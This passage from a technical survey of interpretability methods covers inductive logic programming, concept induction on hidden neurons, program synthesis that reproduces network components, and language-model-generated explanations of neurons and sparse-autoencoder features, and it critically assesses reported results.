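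For the last-letter task, h is 1 and b is 4 (head, tail, empty and the last-letter relation itself). With two arguments, three variables and three conditions, there are 70,254 possible rules. These rules can form about 2.5 billion hypotheses of one or two rules each. Without a limit on the number of rules, the number of hypotheses has more than 21,000 digits.

Language bias can remove most of these before the search begins. The table applies three restrictions, one after another.

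| Restriction | Possible conditions | Possible rules | Hypotheses with one or two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the limits above | 36 | 70,254 | 2,467,847,385 |
| The conclusion is always "B is the last letter of A" | 36 | 7,806 | 30,470,721 |
| A and C are lists, B is a letter, and "empty" has one argument | 10 | 175 | 15,400 |
| No impossible combinations of conditions | 8 | 61 | 1,891 |

The last restriction comes from the background knowledge. An empty list has no head or tail, no list is its own tail, and two lists can't be each other's tails. A program can deduce these facts before it processes any examples. A rule with contradictory conditions never applies, so deleting it shortens a hypothesis without changing its predictions, and the restriction can't remove an optimal solution. In this small case, the restriction removes 88% of the remaining hypotheses. The reduction in other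 tasks depends on how many conditions exclude each other. In Broden, for example, no pixel has two colour labels, so a search could skip all 55 pairs of colours joined with AND.

Other kinds of language bias can remove the solution. Some ILP programs accept only rules that follow a template, or metarule. The "chain" metarule allows rules of the form "P holds between A and B if Q holds between A and C, and R holds between C and B". Rule 2 has this form, but rule 1 has three conditions, so the metarule excludes the two-rule solution. If the background knowledge also contains a relation for reversing a list, the chain metarule allows a different solution, reversing the word and taking the head. Whether a template does harm therefore depends on which other relations are available, and users often can't tell in advance. Cropper and Morel call the choice of metarules the major problem with this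 approach. The restriction is written down, though, so someone who gets a poor result can check what it excluded.

### Learning one rule at a time

Older ILP systems, such as FOIL, Progol and Aleph, build a hypothesis one rule at a time. They find a rule that covers some positive examples, set those examples aside, and repeat with the rest. This is often fast, but the hypothesis may be longer than necessary. Suppose there are six positive examples and three equally long rules, none of which covers a negative example. Rule P covers examples 1 to 4, rule Q covers 1, 2 and 5, and rule R covers 3, 4 and 6. A learner that picks the rule with the widest coverage starts with P, then adds Q to cover example 5 and R to cover example 6. It returns all three rules, although Q and R alone cover all six examples.

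Cropper and Morel say systems that judge rules separately also struggle with recursive programs, because they need examples suited to each rule. Rule 2 above, for instance, does nothing without rule 1. Cropper and Morel add that these systems tend to learn overly specific rules.

A learner can also fail while building a single rule. Suppose the target is "a or b but not both", and the four combinations of a and b are equally common.

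| a | b | Example |
|---|---|---|
| false | false | negative |
| true | false | positive |
| false | true | positive |
| true | true | negative |

A greedy learner might start with a rule that has no conditions and add whichever condition most increases the share of covered examples that are positive. With no conditions, the rule covers two positives and two negatives, so the share is 50%. Adding "a" leaves one positive and one negative, so the share is still 50%, and the same is true of "b", "not a" and "not b". Adding "a" would be the right step, because "a and not b" covers one positive and no negatives, but the learner can't identify it from the share, which doesn't change when "a" is added alone.

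In practice, an irrelevant condition is likely to look better than a relevant one. Suppose each case occurs ten times, and some unrelated condition holds for 11 of the 20 positives and 9 of the 20 negatives. Positives make up 55% of the examples it covers, so the learner adds it and never removes it. Looking two conditions ahead solves this problem, but the learner then has to test every pair. Two-condition lookahead would still fail if the target were "an odd number of a, b and c are true", because the share of positives stays at 50% until all three conditions are in the rule.

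A neuron could behave like this, for instance by firing on pictures that contain a cat or a car but not both. La Rosa and Gilpin's optimal search couldn't find that description either, because its formulas can use each concept only once.

### Popper's loop

Cropper and Morel's system, Popper, tests whole hypotheses and learns from each one that fails. It repeats three steps:

1. Generate a hypothesis that satisfies all the constraints so far, trying shorter ones first.
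2. Test it on the examples, and stop if it is a solution.
3. Otherwise, turn the failure into new constraints on which hypotheses it may generate.

A constraint solver handles the first step, so Popper never has to list the whole space. In two of Cropper and Morel's experiments, the spaces contained about 10^6 and 10^16 possible rules. They illustrate the loop with eight hypotheses about last letters:

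| B is the last letter of A if… | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. B is the first letter of A | Tested, covers no positive example |
| 2. B is the first letter of A, and A is empty | Pruned because of 1 |
| 3. B is the second letter of A | Tested, covers "emma" and "m" |
| 4. B is the first letter of A reversed | Tested, is a solution |
| 5. B is the first letter of A and of A reversed | Pruned because of 1 |
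| 6. B is the second letter of A, or the first letter of A reversed | Pruned because of 3 |
| 7. B is the second or third letter of A | Pruned because of 3 |
| 8. B is the second-to-last letter of A, or the last letter of its tail | Not tested |

Hypothesis 1 is too specific because it misses a positive example. Hypotheses 2 and 5 add conditions to its rule, which can't make the rule cover more examples, so they miss that example too. Hypothesis 3 is too general because it covers a negative example. Hypotheses 6 and 7 add another rule to it, which can't make it cover fewer examples, so they also cover the negative example. Pruning these four hypotheses therefore loses no solutions.

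Popper finds these relatives by comparing the text of the rules. One rule is at least as general as another if, after renaming variables, everything in it also appears in the other. This test, called subsumption, never reports a relationship that doesn't exist, but it can miss one between two rules that look different, in which case Popper prunes less than it could. Popper discards no optimal solution and tries short hypotheses first, so the first solution it finds is optimal within the user's limits on length.

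The loop can also learn "a or b but not both". Suppose the available conditions are a, b, "not a" and "not b", with at most two conditions per rule and two rules per hypothesis. This gives 55 hypotheses. Popper first tests the four that consist of one rule with one condition. Each covers one positive example and one negative example, so each is both too specific and too general. Those four failures rule out 48 of the other 51 hypotheses. The remaining three are the target, its opposite ("both or neither") and one that contradicts itself. The greedy learner used the same four tests only to compare scores, so it got no information from them.

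After testing "a", Popper prunes "a and not b", which is not a solution by itself. It does not prune the two-rule hypothesis "a and not b, or b and not a", which is neither a specialisation nor a generalisation of "a". If that hypothesis is the target, a learner that discarded the rule "a and not b" from every hypothesis would lose it.

### When a useless rule is needed

When a hypothesis covers no positive examples, Popper can also discard every larger hypothesis that contains its rules. Some of those larger hypotheses are solutions, but none is optimal if the rules don't depend on each other, because deleting the rules that cover no positive examples would leave a shorter solution.

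Recursive rules do. Suppose the positive examples are that "alan" ends in "n" and "turing" in "g". Rule 1 from the beginning of this section applies only to words with one letter, so it covers neither example. Discarding every hypothesis that contains it would also discard the correct two-rule program, in which rule 2 shortens each word until rule 1 applies. Popper therefore uses this kind of pruning only for hypotheses in which no condition uses a relation that the rules themselves define. (One sentence in the paper says that this class includes recursive programs, but the paper's own definition and examples exclude them.)

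### What a wrong example does

Popper's guarantee assumes that every example is labelled correctly. Suppose "anna" is mistakenly given as a negative example of a word ending in "a". Every correct hypothesis covers "anna", so Popper prunes them all as too general. It then returns either nothing or a longer program that makes an exception for "anna". The guarantee still holds for the examples as given, but those examples now rule out every correct program.

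Cropper and Morel say that their 2020 version of Popper can't handle noise. Aleph can, but it doesn't guarantee an optimal solution. ILASP3, another system in their comparison, does both by penalising each example a hypothesis gets wrong and minimising the total penalty. But it has to list every possible rule in advance, so it struggles when rules have many conditions.

Safe pruning is still possible with noisy examples, but it removes less. If a hypothesis misses p positives and wrongly covers n negatives, all its specialisations miss at least p positives and all its generalisations wrongly cover at least n negatives. If the best hypothesis so far makes e errors, a program can discard the specialisations when p ≥ e and the generalisations when n ≥ e. With clean examples a solution makes no errors, so one error of either kind is enough to prune. But if the best hypothesis so far makes 30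 errors, and another misses 12 positives and wrongly covers 25 negatives, the program can reject that hypothesis but not its specialisations or generalisations. This is similar to how La Rosa and Gilpin use upper bounds on IoU, and it also prunes little when every hypothesis fits poorly.

### Concept induction on hidden neurons

Researchers have applied concept induction, a relative of ILP, to neurons. It learns descriptions such as "images that contain a sink", written in description logic, a family of logics for defining classes. The positive examples are images that activate a neuron strongly, and the negative examples are images that activate it weakly or not at all. The background knowledge records which objects each image contains and how classes of objects are related, for instance that every skyscraper is a building.

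The best-known program for this, DL-Learner, starts from a very general description and refines it step by step, calling a separate reasoning program to check each candidate. Sarker and Hitzler (2018) report in *Efficient Concept Induction for Description Logics* that one run on annotated images can take over two hours, and that explaining a network may need thousands of runs. Their faster alternative, ECII, calls the reasoning program only once. It tries every description of the form "a B that is neither a D nor an E", with at most three classes, and keeps the 50 most accurate. It then joins up to three of these with "or" and again keeps only the best. They acknowledge that ECII will miss some solutions.

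Accuracy in this table is the share of examples that a description classifies correctly:

| Task | Statements in the background knowledge | DL-Learner | ECII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Reasoner | 4,666 | 1.000 in 0.1 s | 0.785 in 5.5 s |
| ADE20K I | 4,714 | 0.926 in 577 s | 0.416 in 2 s |
| ADE20K II | 7,300 | 1.000 in 983 s | 0.673 in 21 s |
| ADE20K III | 12,193 | 0.375 in 4,500 s (time limit) | 0.937 in 51 s |

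In the Moral Reasoner task, "guilty" is a perfect description. DL-Learner found it almost at once, but ECII missed it and returned answers such as "the plan is not known, or not careful, or guilty". Sarker and Hitzler suspect that ECII's quick approximate score ranked "guilty" too low. On ADE20K III, DL-Learner ran for 75 minutes and returned "images that contain something". Its algorithm has theoretical correctness results, but they are of little use if time runs out early in the search.

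Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods for Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis*, used ECII because DL-Learner couldn't handle their background knowledge, a hierarchy of about two million classes from Wikipedia. They looked for labels for 64 neurons in a late layer of a scene-classification network and kept only ECII's top label for each. To test the labels, they collected new pictures from Google Images and counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of its pictures activated the neuron. They confirmed labels for 20 neurons, and 19 of these also passed a statistical test against pictures for other labels.

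Dalal and colleagues confirmed 19 distinct labels for concept induction, 14 for GPT-4 and 5 for CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model trained on images and text. They conclude that concept induction did best in this test, which is true by that count. But GPT-4's labels passed both tests for 25 neurons, compared with 19 for concept induction and 8 for CLIP-Dissect.

Many of the labels that failed had scored highly during the search. ECII scores a description by its "coverage", the number of positive images it covers plus the number of negative images it excludes, divided by the total number of images. *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2026) lists the labels for the same network, all with coverage above 0.96. For neuron 60, the label "paper towels and jar" has a coverage of 0.999, but none of the 87 new images activated the neuron.

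The score probably causes much of the problem. If there are 10 positive images and 990 negative ones, a description that fits no image has a coverage of 0.99. With two million classes, chance fits are also likely, and a more thorough search might only add more of them. Some of the failed labels may still be right, since pictures from the web differ from the photographs in the original dataset. For example, most of the crosswalk pictures that failed to activate the crosswalk neuron were computer-generated.

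Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the procedure with another dataset and network. They confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons, and 29 passed the statistical test. Six of the 32 are labelled "snowy mountain", one of the ten scene types the network was trained to recognise. In a layer this close to the output, a label may show little more than which scene type the neuron helps the network recognise.

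Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, went back to DL-Learner, with a limit of 60 seconds per run. They described small patches of farm images by measurements of texture, edges and shape, and ran DL-Learner on each of 105,000 combinations of a neuron and a family of measurements. It returned a description for 77,027 of them. They could test 48,013 of these on new images, and 13,164 passed, or about 13% of all combinations. For one family of shape measurements, all 7,759 runs that returned a description returned "Thing", the class that contains everything. That family has 72 measurements, more than any other, so 60 seconds may have been too short. The paper doesn't report longer runs, so we can't tell how many explanations were missed because of the time limit.

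ILP rules can also express relations between concepts that AND, OR and NOT alone cannot, such as one part of a picture lying above another. *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP* (2021), by Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid, combines ILP with concept analysis, which looks for human concepts in a network's activations. But a detector has to decide whether each concept is present, and its mistakes become false statements in the background knowledge.

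Neither ECII nor time-limited DL-Learner gives the kind of guarantee Popper does. A program for neurons could prune as Popper does, and users could state its language bias just as explicitly. It would be harder to handle a neuron's activation, which is a matter of degree, because Popper needs examples that are either positive or negative. Dalal and colleagues treated images as positive if they produced at least 80% of the neuron's highest activation and as negative if they produced at most 20%. They left out the images in between, and in the 2026 version of the study they call these cut-offs their "best guess". Even a rule that separated the two groups perfectly might fail on the omitted images, and different cut-offs could make a different rule optimal.

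## Searching for programs that reproduce a network's parts

Most parts of a network output numbers, and some carry out a calculation in several steps. A program can describe both. Program synthesis means finding a program in a given language that meets a specification, usually a set of inputs and the outputs they should produce. To explain part of a network, researchers record its inputs and outputs, then search for a program that reproduces them. In *Narcissus*, Hinnerichs, Dumančić and Yorke-Smith (2026) point out that checking a candidate program takes little computation, but finding one that passes takes a lot.

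### How fast the number of programs grows

A straight-line program is a list of instructions that run in order, without loops or branches. If a language has 20 primitives, or basic instructions, there are 20 choices for each step and so 20^n programs of length n.

| Length | Programs | Time to test them all at a million per second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8,000 | 0.008 seconds |
| 6 | 6.4 × 10^7 | 64 seconds |
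| 10 | 1.0 × 10^13 | 119 days |
| 15 | 3.3 × 10^19 | about a million years |

Real languages allow even more possible programs, because each instruction must also specify which earlier results it uses. The number grows even faster for nested expressions. If every operator takes two inputs, an expression four levels deep can contain 15 operators, and one five levels deep can contain 31. With only three operators to choose from, that gives about 14 million combinations at depth four and 6 × 10^14 at depth five.

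A common shortcut is to merge programs that give the same outputs on all the examples. If the only inputs are 0 and 2, "x + x" and "x × x" both return 0 and 4, so the search keeps one and never builds on the other. The search can still find a program that fits the examples if one exists, but the two programs differ on an input of 3, so it may keep the one that describes the network wrongly. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) reports that even with merging, the search space grows faster than exponentially with program depth.

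To find programs longer than a few instructions, researchers therefore need to avoid most of the search. They can simplify the network first, train a network whose parts are easy to convert into code, or ask a language model to propose programs.

### Simplifying the network before searching

*Opening the AI Black Box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPS, an early system of the first kind. It works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update a memory, called the hidden state, after each item. MIPS turns such a network into Python code in four steps.

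1. Train the smallest network that does the task perfectly. Five numbers set the network's size, which gives about 75 million possible sizes. MIPS tries larger and larger networks until one works, then searches backwards for a smaller one.
2. Simplify the weights. Doubling a number in the hidden state and halving every weight that reads it changes nothing about the network's behaviour. MIPS uses this kind of freedom to turn as many weights as possible into zeros, ones and other whole numbers.
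3. Make the hidden states discrete. If they fall into four tight clusters, MIPS treats them as two bits. If they lie on a grid, it treats them as whole numbers. The values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, are all 0.2 plus a multiple of 1.5, so they stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5.
4. Find formulas. The network is now a lookup table that gives the next state and the output for each state and input. For bits, MIPS writes out a formula that covers every case, looks for a shorter one based on how many bits are 1, and keeps the shortest. For whole numbers, it tries a linear formula and then a brute-force search over formulas built from ten operations.

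The third step makes the search much smaller because each variable gets its own formula. With 20 primitives, finding two formulas of length three separately means testing at most 16,000 candidates, compared with 64 million for finding both at once.

On the task of adding two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters. MIPS returned a short loop with two variables, one for the output digit and one for the carry. As in addition on paper, the output digit is 1 if an odd number of the three digits (the two inputs and the carry) are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two of them are. Because the result is a program, Michaud and colleagues could also prove that it adds any two binary numbers correctly. Simplifying the weights made a large difference to some programs. For the sum of the last five numbers, MIPS produced code that stores the five numbers and adds them, but without this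 step the code was full of constants such as 198 and 483.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. The benchmark includes only tasks that the recurrent networks had learned perfectly, so the 30 failures are all failures to extract a program. Michaud and colleagues list the method that each task needs in the last step:

| Needed in the last step | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Linear formula | 18 | 17 |
| Formula over bits | 15 | 10 |
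| Brute-force search for a formula | 27 | 5 |
| Something MIPS can't provide | 2 | 0 |

For comparison, GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from 2023, solved 30 of the tasks when given a pair of example lists and three attempts for each. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not.

Most failures are on tasks that need the brute-force search, but Michaud and colleagues trace the two main problems to the step before it, which converts hidden states to whole numbers. A longer search for formulas would solve neither problem. Sometimes the hidden states are noisy, so MIPS assigns a few of them to the wrong whole number. The lookup table then contains errors, and no simple formula fits every entry. Michaud and colleagues note that a person could still recognise the formula from such a table. MIPS can't, for much the same reason that Popper fails when one example has the wrong label. Other networks,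 such as those that report the most frequent number so far, store a continuous quantity, and rounding their states to whole numbers destroys that information.

The third step also involves an exhaustive search, in which MIPS tries every way of matching clusters to bit patterns. There are 24 ways for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 2 × 10^13 for four. This growth may be why MIPS found a program for the parity of the last three bits but not for the parity of the last four, which requires four bits of memory.

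### Programs from ordinary transformers

MIPS explains networks deliberately made as small as possible. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) start from small transformers trained in the usual way. They translate the whole network into a program, using a language whose instructions mirror what attention heads and MLPs do. The translation is exact if a fixed linear operation can replace layer normalisation, a step that rescales activations. They then delete everything unnecessary from the program.

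The exact translation gives every route through the network its own variables, so it becomes enormous. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, a network with one layer of four heads translates to 56 lines of code, and one with four layers translates to 16,201,616. Keeping or deleting each line of the longer program would give 2^16,201,616 possibilities. Huang and colleagues avoid testing each one by unfolding the program in stages and training a mask over its parts, with a penalty for keeping too many. Both translations shrink to equivalent three-line programs, which count how often each character has occurred and use the counts as scores for the answer.

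Huang and colleagues count a program as successful if it agrees with the network on at least 90% of inputs. They found successful programs for 8 of 11 algorithmic tasks and 9 of 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by rules, such as correctly nested brackets. All of these programs came from networks that also worked on inputs longer than those in their training data. The researchers argue that the networks that fail on longer inputs probably have no short program to find, and they regard the failed extractions as a discovery about those networks.

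A network that breaks on longer inputs may rely on many special cases, so it is plausible that no short program describes it. But training a mask is not a complete search, so its failure can't show that no short program exists. The method also found no program for five language networks that did work on longer inputs. One of them handles brackets nested up to three deep. Its extraction failed because the linear replacement for layer normalisation didn't work, even though the method found programs for depths of 2, 4 and 12. Huang and colleagues accept that their method can miss a short program for this reason, but they think it is uncommon.

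### Training a network that converts to code

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, avoid the difficulty of extracting a program from an ordinary transformer by changing the network. In an ordinary transformer, many features overlap in the residual stream. Their Discrete Transformer instead keeps a list of separate numbers, and each part appends one. An attention head can only copy one number from one position, and each small MLP reads two numbers and outputs one.

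Training needs gradual adjustments, so each part of the network can't be limited to a single input from the start. Instead, each part begins by reading a weighted mixture of everything available. As a setting called the temperature falls from 10 to 0.1 during training, the mixture narrows until each part reads a single number.

Zhang and colleagues then convert each part separately. For each head, they check whether it always copies from a fixed distance back or always picks the largest or smallest number in some window. For each MLP, they record inputs and outputs and run PySR, a program that evolves formulas by mutating and recombining them. PySR isn't guaranteed to find the best formula, but with two inputs the search space is fairly small. Finally, they substitute these pieces backwards from the output until only the original inputs remain. For the parity of the last two bits, the result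 simplifies to x + y − 2xy, which is 1 when exactly one of the bits x and y is 1.

The extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 integer tasks and had small errors on five tasks with continuous quantities, which MIPS can't handle. Zhang and colleagues report a perfect score for MIPS on 21 of the same 24 tasks and conclude that the two methods perform comparably. But MIPS solved only about half of its own benchmark, so these 24 tasks are mostly easy for it, and the comparison shows little about harder programs.

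The limit of two inputs per MLP is a form of language bias, and Zhang and colleagues tested what it excludes. The parity of three bits depends on all three at once, and a small network failed on it with two inputs per MLP but succeeded with three. But allowing four inputs made the extracted formula for addition modulo 3 about ten times less accurate than allowing two. They attribute this to the larger space PySR had to search.

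This method starts from a task and trains a new network, so it doesn't explain an existing one. An ordinary transformer might solve the same task differently, and the paper's experiments show how easily that happens. The Discrete Transformer normally finds the larger of two numbers by arithmetic in an MLP. When Zhang and colleagues removed the MLPs, it learned to use an attention head that copies the larger number. In a task about a spring, they prevented the network from reading the two most recent positions, and it found a different but equivalent equation. In each case both programs are correct, so we can't tell from correctness which one another network uses.

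Someone could train a Discrete Transformer to imitate an existing network, but this would show only that the resulting program matches the network's outputs, so the approach makes more sense for replacing a network than for explaining it. Replacement would be attractive if discrete networks performed as well as ordinary ones. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023), which Zhang and colleagues build on, reports performance on par with standard transformers of comparable size on small algorithmic and language tasks, but these networks are still far from a modern language model.

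### Asking a language model to write the program

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (June 2026), Hayes, Li and Andreas applied program synthesis to four language models trained for other purposes: BERT-base, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B. They published programs for all 1,664 attention heads in these models. Each program is a Python function that takes a text and predicts how strongly the head attends from each word to every other word. Unlike a description in English, it can run inside the model in place of the head's own attention.

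The procedure for each head is as follows.

1. Run the model on simple children's stories and record the head's attention weights.
2. Keep the strongest 2.5% of the weights and summarise them in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens.
3. Ask a language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, to write a function that reproduces the pattern. The function can use standard tools for analysing grammar.
4. Run the function on real sentences and measure how far its predictions are from the head's weights.
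5. Show the language model the sentences on which the function did best and worst, and ask for one revision.
6. Keep whichever version does better on stories set aside for this purpose.

The whole project used fewer than 4,000 candidate programs, or about 2.4 per head, and cost about $150, or 9 cents per head. This is an extremely small search compared with La Rosa and Gilpin's beam search, which scores about 54,000 formulas for each neuron. The project relies on the language model to make good guesses.

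To evaluate the programs, Hayes and colleagues extend IoU to tables of numbers. Let A be the head's attention weights and B the program's. Then

IoU = Σ min(A, B) / Σ max(A, B),

where both sums run over every pair of words. If all the weights were 0 or 1, this would be the ordinary IoU. Suppose a head processes three words, and the program always attends to the first one.

| Attention from | Head's weights on words 1, 2, 3 | Program's weights | Sum of minimums | Sum of maximums |
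|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Word 2 | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Word 3 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

The IoU is 2.4/3.6, or 0.67. The first row matches automatically because, in all of these models except BERT, a word can attend only to itself and earlier words. This slightly inflates the score for short texts.

### How much each head's own search missed

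Hayes and colleagues also tested every program on the other heads in the same model. For nearly every head, some program written for a different head fitted better than the one written for it.

| Model | Heads that another head's program fits better | Mean IoU of own program | Mean IoU of best program | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 138 of 144 (95.8%) | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 703 of 704 (99.9%) | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.39 |

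These differences put a lower bound on what the searches missed. All the programs are Python functions of the same kind, so a program written for head 7 was also a possible answer when the language model was working on head 3. If it fits head 3 better, the search for head 3 missed it. There may be an even better program that nobody wrote for any head. In symbols, for each head,

IoU of the best possible program ≥ IoU of the best program written ≥ IoU of the head's own program.

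The search therefore fell short by at least the difference between the last two terms, which averages 0.15 for GPT-2 and 0.39 for TinyLlama. For TinyLlama, the best program written has more than twice the IoU of the head's own program.

The percentages of heads best fit by their own program are less informative than they look, because low percentages could simply mean that many heads behave almost identically and their programs are nearly interchangeable. If the best-fitting program were picked at random, each head would have a 1 in 144 chance of getting its own program in GPT-2 and a 1 in 704 chance in TinyLlama, so we would expect one such head in each model. The actual numbers are six in GPT-2 and one in TinyLlama. However, the differences in mean IoU are much too large for the programs to be nearly interchangeable, since their scores would then be nearly equal.

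There are two reasons to lower the bound slightly. The search chose programs by Jensen–Shannon distance, another measure of how far apart two sets of weights are, so some programs that lost on IoU might have done better on that measure. Picking the best of 704 programs also favors those that scored well by chance, if the same stories are used to pick and to score. Neither effect seems likely to explain a difference of 0.39. The absolute scores are less certain, since the paper's main text gives higher averages for the best programs, 0.69 for GPT-2 and 0.74 for TinyLlama.

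The misses probably have several causes. The language model made only about two attempts per head, and its prompt showed only the strongest weights. Hayes and colleagues also found that it sometimes reports patterns that aren't there, such as a diagonal in a BERT head. Trying every program on every head recovers some of the missed explanations with little computation. For TinyLlama, this takes about 496,000 comparisons but no further calls to the language model.

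We can't tell how much is still missing. A Python program could contain the network's own weights and reproduce the head exactly. The best possible IoU is therefore always 1, but a program that achieves it this way explains nothing. We would like to know the best IoU that a short, readable program can reach, and this method gives no upper bound on that.

### Replacing heads with their programs

A program can match a head's attention weights without capturing what matters for the model's output. Hayes and colleagues tested for this by replacing heads with their best programs, starting with the best-fitting ones. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16%. When they used a simple positional baseline instead of the programs, replacing only 5% of TinyLlama's heads raised its perplexity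 by more than 1,000%. Programs with a higher IoU raised perplexity less, with a rank correlation above 0.9 in every model.

The perplexity tests used the same kind of stories as the search, so Hayes and colleagues also tried six multiple-choice tests on science and common sense. They report no significant loss after replacing 30 to 40% of heads. But each test had only 200 questions, so a score can easily move three or four percentage points by chance, and small losses might not show.

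Their other baseline replaces each head with a random program from the wrong category, for instance a grammatical program for a head that attends to the first word. With a quarter of its heads replaced, Llama-3B scored 48% on PIQA and 52% on COPA, no better than guessing on tests with two options per question. The paper notes that the categories overlap too much for these programs to be cleanly "wrong", but the result still shows that the models don't work with just any attention pattern.

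These tests don't show that the programs explain a quarter of what the model does. Many of the best-fitting heads attend mostly to the first word. A head's attention weights must add up to 1 even when no earlier word is relevant, and in many models the surplus goes to the first word. Such a head is easy to imitate, and earlier studies found that many heads can be removed. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that many high-scoring programs are not very complex. They also suspect that some small improvements in test scores came from an effect like pruning, where removing useless parts helps the model.

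Ablating the same heads would be a better comparison. If that also raised perplexity by about 16%, the programs would have contributed nothing. A wrong-category program is a much weaker comparison, because it makes a nearly idle head copy irrelevant information into the residual stream, which is probably worse than removing the head. Reporting results separately for heads that don't favour the first word would also help.

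The programs also predict only where a head attends, and the model's original weights still determine what it copies from there. If a program predicts that a head attends to the subject of the verb, we still don't know whether the head passes on the subject's number, its meaning or something else.

### Searching around a language model's guesses

Hayes and colleagues suggest more rounds of revision with better feedback. Results from Hinnerichs and colleagues make it look more promising to use the language model's programs as hints for a systematic search. They compared the two approaches on synthesis tasks with a fixed programming language, though they didn't study neural networks.

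Their system, also called Narcissus, asks a language model for a few programs before the search begins. It then builds programs from the language's rules, first trying the instructions that the proposals use in similar places. Narcissus solved 40 of 100 puzzles from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning with coloured grids. The proposals alone solved 13, and unguided enumeration solved 4. Even wrong proposals often contained useful fragments. Repeatedly showing the language model its errors helped much less, raising the number solved from 7 to 8 on a related set of 160 puzzles.

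Hints can also keep a search from finding the solution. An older way of using them gives very little weight to any instruction that doesn't appear in the proposals. On 587 bit-manipulation tasks where the proposals were poor, unguided enumeration solved 302, while two searches guided this way solved 102 and 57. Narcissus, which always gives every instruction some weight, solved 350. Hinnerichs and colleagues say that bad proposals can then delay finding a solution but not prevent it. The weights alone don't rule out a solution, but a search can still miss it because each search stops after a million programs or five minutes, and one of the two versions of Narcissus uses a beam that permanently discards candidates.

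The same idea could work for attention heads, using a small language with instructions such as "attend to the previous word" and "attend to the subject". Scoring a million programs per head would need much more computing than Hayes and colleagues used, but no extra calls to a language model. It would be hard to decide when to stop, though. Narcissus can stop as soon as a program passes every example, but a short program will rarely match a head exactly, so there would be no way to tell whether more searching would find a better one.

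## Language models as generators of hypotheses

Hayes and colleagues asked a language model for programs that could replace attention heads. Researchers more often give a language model texts on which a neuron fires and ask for a short description, in words, of what the texts have in common, such as "mentions of cats". They then score the description by how well it predicts where else the neuron fires. The result depends on which descriptions the language model happens to generate, because no program works through a list of candidates.

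### From a single guess to repeated experiments

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) introduced this method and applied it to 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. OpenAI's researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts. For each neuron, they picked the 20 texts on which it fired most strongly and asked GPT-4 for a short explanation (Atkinson and Feucht, *Automated Interpretability*, 2024). They then computed the correlation score described earlier. For this score, a second language model, the simulator, predicts the neuron's activation at every token (a word or part of a word).

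Just over 1,000 of GPT-4's explanations of neurons, about one in 300, scored 0.8 or more, and the vast majority scored poorly. A low score could mean either that GPT-4 missed a good description or that the neuron has none, for instance because it is polysemantic.

To get units with a single meaning, researchers now often explain the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list, often 16,000 or more. In the version that Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, describe, it turns the activations x into features f, and then f into a reconstruction x̂:

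f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_pre) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁. The squared term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the λ term pushes most features to zero.

Explaining so many features requires a cheap way to score the explanations. In 2024, the research group EleutherAI replaced the simulator's token-by-token predictions with two simpler tasks. In detection, a language model reads an explanation and decides which whole texts should activate the feature. In fuzzing, it decides whether the tokens highlighted in a text are the ones that should activate the feature. Explaining and scoring 1.5 million features this way would cost about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

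*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAIA, an agent that explains neurons in image networks by running experiments rather than relying on a single guess. It can fetch the 15 images that activate a neuron most, generate new images and edit existing ones. In one experiment, described in MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, adding a bow tie to a picture of a face raised a neuron's response. The original photographs alone couldn't have separated the effect of the bow tie from that of the face. Such experiments cost more than a single guess. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that running MAIA on 100 neurons in each of two networks cost about $65 for one and $116 for the other, including repeat runs for the 10 to 20 neurons in each that got no description the first time.

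### One feature through a full cycle

Han and colleagues' system, SAGE, tests several hypotheses about each feature. A language model proposes about four hypotheses from the ten texts that activate the feature most. For each hypothesis, the model writes a new text that should activate the feature if the hypothesis is correct, and SAGE measures whether it does. The model then accepts the hypothesis, rejects it, rewords it, or keeps it and tries another text. This continues until the model has accepted or rejected every hypothesis or reached a turn limit.

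One of the features comes from layer 23 of the language model Qwen3-4B. Neuronpedia, a public database of features, describes it as detecting English negative contractions with "n't". If so, it should fire on "won't" and "don't". SAGE tested both, and the activation was zero each time. The revised explanation is that the feature detects the ending of "can't".

EleutherAI's scores could easily miss this mistake because they compare activating texts with random ones, few of which contain "won't". SAGE searched for counterexamples and found two, which are enough to refute the broad description. The narrow description could still be wrong however many tests it passes, because SAGE tests only the exceptions its language model generates.

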